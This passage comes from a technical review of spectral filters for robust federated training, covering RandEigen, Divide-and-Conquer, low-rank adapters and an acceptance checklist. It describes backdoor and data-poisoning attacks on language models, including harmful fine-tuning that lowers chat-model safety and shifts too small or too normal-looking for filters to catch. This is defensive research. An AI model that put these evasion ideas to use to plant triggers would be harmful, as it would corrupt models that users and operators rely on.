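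The proof links two problems without showing that either is hard. Choudhary and colleagues usually say that finding the direction takes on the order of d³ operations, but they also give a figure of order n²d, ignoring logarithms, for approximate answers, which is much smaller when there are few participants. For their own model, with d = 320,000 parameters and n = 100 participants, d³ is about 3 × 10¹⁶ and n²d is about 3 × 10⁹. The shortcut of finding top eigenvectors in 320 blocks of 1,000 coordinates takes on the order of 3 × 10¹¹ operations, about 100 times as many as an exact filter on the whole vectors.

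So the bottleneck isn't fundamental for a server with tens or hundreds of participants. It is more serious when n and d are both large, as in private training with 518,000 gradients per step. Even then, nearly linear-time estimators exist in theory. Choudhary and colleagues mention two but use neither. They know of no suitable solver for the first when d is large, and the analysis of the second requires knowing how many directions the attackers use.

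### Filtering on a sample of the coordinates

Divide-and-Conquer, which Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021) proposed in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, saves computation by using only a random subset of the coordinates at a time. The server finds the direction of largest variance within the subset and marks the vectors that lie furthest out along it. It repeats this with several subsets, then averages the full-length vectors that it never marked. In the paper's experiments, this was 2.5 to 12 times more resilient than earlier rules.

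Unlike block-wise filtering, the method keeps or drops each participant as a whole. But a small sample can miss the attack. Suppose the server samples 10,000 of a billion coordinates, and the attackers have spread their shift evenly over the full billion. The sample then contains only √(10,000/10⁹) ≈ 0.3% of the shift's length, while the variance among honest participants in a typical direction is unchanged. A shift must therefore be about 316 times longer to stand out, the same factor as for a block-wise filter with 100,000 blocks.

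Sampling can also miss a shift concentrated in a few parameters. If the shift affects only 1,000 of the billion parameters, 99% of samples contain none of them, and five samples would all miss it about 95% of the time. A dense random projection avoids this problem.

Divide-and-Conquer also starts each round of sampling from the full set of vectors, so it can miss attackers who use several directions. An ordinary filter would catch them in later passes. Lee and colleagues similarly object that the method checks only the dominant direction, so it doesn't limit the error against an attacker who adapts to it.

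Divide-and-Conquer's filter performed well in the tests by Tripathi and colleagues, but their network had only 10,000 parameters. A sample of a few thousand coordinates covers much of a network that size, so the result is weak evidence that sampling would work with a billion parameters. With 100 participants, sampling is unnecessary because the filter can use the Gram matrix instead.

### Training tests of RandEigen

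Lee and colleagues ran the most varied training tests of a spectral filter. In the image tests, 100 participants trained classifiers with about 260,000 parameters for 100 rounds. In the text test, 20 participants fine-tuned BERT, which had about 134 million parameters, for 20 rounds to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Up to a fifth of the participants were corrupt in the main tests.

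The table shows accuracy without an attack and under Choudhary and colleagues' attack with ε = 0.2.

| Task | Plain average | Block-wise filter | RandEigen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, no attack | 94.5% | 93.0% | 94.5% |
| Clothing, no attack | 81.1% | 81.1% | 81.1% |
| Film reviews, no attack | 94.5% | 92.9% | 92.5% |
| Digits, attack | 10.0% | 9.8% | 93.4% |
| Clothing, attack | 8.8% | 10.1% | 76.8% |
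| Film reviews, attack | 44.8% | 43.7% | 92.7% |

Without attackers, RandEigen did not measurably reduce accuracy on images and reduced it by two percentage points on film reviews. Under attack, the block-wise filter was no better than the plain average, while RandEigen kept most of the accuracy.

RandEigen also worked against backdoors, which make a model misbehave whenever an input contains a secret trigger. It cut the backdoors' success rate from 20–35% to 3–14% on images and from 100% to 7% on film reviews. In ordinary centralised training, two attacks that plant bad examples in the training data succeeded 87% and 93% of the time without a defence, and less than 5% of the time with RandEigen. Lee and colleagues report similar results up to ε = 0.33, beyond which the defence failed.

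The paper's abstract gives a total of ten attacks, but only nine are distinct. The total seems to include Choudhary and colleagues' attack twice, once for images and once for text.

These results are encouraging, but the attack in the table targets the fixed thresholds of earlier filters, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, and RandEigen has no such threshold. Its high accuracy is therefore weak evidence that it would withstand an attack designed against it. RandEigen also beats a block-wise filter, but the comparison omits the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean, so we can't tell whether it beats these much simpler rules.

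### Language models

The largest model on which anyone has tested a spectral filter with full-length updates seems to have 410 million parameters. In *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning*, Huang, Shao and Baluta (2025) used RandEigen while 30 participants fine-tuned Pythia language models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. They filtered each layer separately and still had to split the largest layers into 8 or 16 pieces to fit them on a processor with 80 GB of memory.

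The memory problem probably comes from RandEigen's projection matrix. The word-embedding layer of the smallest Pythia model has about 26 million parameters. RandEigen would project them onto about 1,700 coordinates, which requires a matrix of about 175 GB. The 30 updates to the layer take up only 3 GB, and their Gram matrix has 900 entries. For BERT as a whole, the projection matrix would be about a terabyte. Lee and colleagues used a processor with 16 GB of memory and don't explain how they fitted the matrix into it.

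Filtering by layer has the same weakness as filtering in blocks. The largest Pythia model in the test has roughly 100 weight matrices, so the error bound could be up to ten times that of a filter on whole updates. The experiment supports using spectral filters on language models in practice, but it doesn't test the dimension-free guarantee at that scale.

In this experiment, some participants trained on text with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, so that they could later prove that the model had learned from their data. The server used RandEigen to filter out their updates and remove this evidence, and it succeeded in every case. When 2 of the 30 participants used watermarked text, only 3.5% of their updates remained, and the pattern was no longer detectable in the finished model.

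Between 48% and 54% of the removed updates came from honest participants, those without a watermark. This hardly affected the model, whose loss rose by at most 0.34%, but all the participants had similar data. If their data had differed, the removed updates might have contained information that no other participant could supply.

When Huang and colleagues gave all participants text from the same language model and switched off the watermark's bias, the filter kept 60% of the "watermarked" updates. About 93% of the updates it removed were clean, matching the share of clean participants, so the filter was in effect discarding 40% of the participants at random. This is a useful baseline for cases where an attacker's updates look honest or where there are no attackers.

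Work on larger language models has used other methods. In *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) defend versions of Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.2 with a neural network that compares participants' updates with one another and with past checkpoints. This method improved accuracy by 1.2% over existing defences, but it isn't a spectral filter, so a filter's error bound doesn't apply to it. It also works on low-rank adapters instead of full updates.

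### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small addition to some of its weight matrices. Each addition is a product LR, where L is tall and narrow and R is short and wide. *FLORIST* (Ramesh and Dass, 2025) gives the example of an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix with an adapter of rank 16. The full matrix has 67 million entries, while L and R together have 262,144, which is 256 times fewer.

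If the same ratio held for a whole model, a billion-parameter update would shrink to about 4 million numbers, and √d would fall from about 32,000 to 2,000. This would greatly reduce communication but improve robustness less, because with 100 participants d doesn't limit the gain from filtering.

Adapters also make it harder to say what the server should average. The simplest method averages all the L factors, averages all the R factors and multiplies the results. With two participants this gives

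(L₁R₁ + L₁R₂ + L₂R₁ + L₂R₂)/4,

whereas the average of their actual updates is (L₁R₁ + L₂R₂)/2. The terms L₁R₂ and L₂R₁ combine one participant's left factor with the other's right factor and correspond to nobody's update.

Averaging the factors separately can erase the update entirely. Suppose the factors are single numbers, and one participant sends L = 1 and R = 1 while the other sends L = −1 and R = −1. Both updates equal 1, so the average should be 1, but each factor averages to 0, so the product of the averages is 0. In general, the average product minus the product of the averages equals the average of (Lᵢ − L̄)(Rᵢ − R̄), where L̄ and R̄ are the average factors, so the error is small when participants' factors are similar.

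In the example, a filter applied to the factors would also measure complete disagreement between two participants whose updates are identical. It could remove an honest participant for factoring the same update differently. A small error in one factor can become a large error in the product if the other factor is large.

One remedy is to freeze R at a common starting value and train only L. The average update is then exactly the average L times R. But freezing R halves the number of trainable parameters, and *Spectral Transformation for Layer-wise Global Rank Discovery in Federated LoRA* (2026) found that it lowered accuracy in comparisons on image models.

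Another remedy is stacking. The server places the L factors side by side and the R factors on top of one another, multiplying each participant's R by that participant's weight. The product of the two stacks is exactly the weighted average of the updates. Its rank can be as high as the sum of the participants' ranks, so Ramesh and Dass compress it by keeping only its largest singular values. In many layers, 6 to 10 values were enough, even though some participants used rank 64.

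Stacking suits a spectral filter, because the filter's output is a set of weights. The server can also filter the actual updates without ever forming them, since the inner product of two updates is

⟨LᵢRᵢ, LⱼRⱼ⟩ = trace((LᵢᵀLⱼ)(RⱼRᵢᵀ)).

Both brackets contain 16 by 16 matrices. For the 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, computing the inner product for each pair of participants takes about 4 million multiply-adds instead of 67 million. Adding the results over all adapted matrices gives the Gram matrix of the complete updates.

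Compressing the average keeps the directions in which the combined update is largest, whether or not the participants agree along them. This is not spectral filtering, although both use singular values. If attackers produce a large shift in one direction, compression alone will probably preserve it, so the server has to filter first.

### Harms that need little bias

A robust mean estimator limits how far an average can move, but a small move can do serious harm. Lee and colleagues say this and exclude attacks that stay within the error bound from the scope of their defence. RandEigen stopped the backdoors in their tests because the corrupted gradients were clear outliers. Lee and colleagues also cite an attack on another kind of training that makes poisoned examples statistically indistinguishable from clean ones inside the model. If an attacker could do the same with gradients, filtering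 would not stop the attack.

Tripathi and colleagues point out that a spectral check may miss a backdoor, because an update that teaches a model to respond to a trigger may lie in the same directions as ordinary learning. Measuring accuracy on normal inputs doesn't reveal the backdoor either, because those inputs don't contain the trigger.

*Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (2024) measured how safe a chat model's answers were when some participants trained it on harmful examples. An automated judge scored the answers, with higher scores meaning safer answers.

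| Aggregation | Safety score, n = 50 | Safety score, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average, no attack | 56.0 | 54.6 |
| Plain average, attack | 11.4 | 9.4 |
| Krum, attack | 10.8 | 14.0 |
| Divide-and-Conquer, attack | 12.9 | 15.2 |

Divide-and-Conquer recovered almost none of the lost safety. With 50 participants, the model's helpfulness score was 4.19, compared with 4.20 without an attack, so checking only helpfulness would not have revealed the attack. A filter on whole updates might have done better, but the corrupt participants trained normally on bad data, so their updates may have looked much like those of honest participants with unusual data.

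Repairing the model after training did work. The server generated its own safety examples and fine-tuned the finished model on them, which raised the safety scores to about 81 and 82, well above the scores without an attack. The server doesn't need to identify the corrupt participants for this, but it does need to know what kind of harm to look for, which is harder when the harm has a secret trigger.

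### Acceptance checklist

Before relying on a spectral filter in a training run, the operator should be able to confirm the following.

1. The filter gives each participant one weight for the whole update. Changing the block size used to read the data leaves the weights unchanged, apart from rounding.
2. With low-rank adapters, the filter compares the products LR, and the server averages those same products.
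3. On trusted updates with the real n and d, the filter removes little weight and costs an acceptable amount of accuracy. The test includes participants with unusual data.
4. The filter beats a trimmed mean under the same attacks, including attacks designed by someone who knows the filter and its settings.
5. The assumed number of corrupt participants is realistic, given how easily one person can register several accounts.
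6. Separate tests of the finished model look for backdoors and unsafe behaviour, whatever the filter's logs show.
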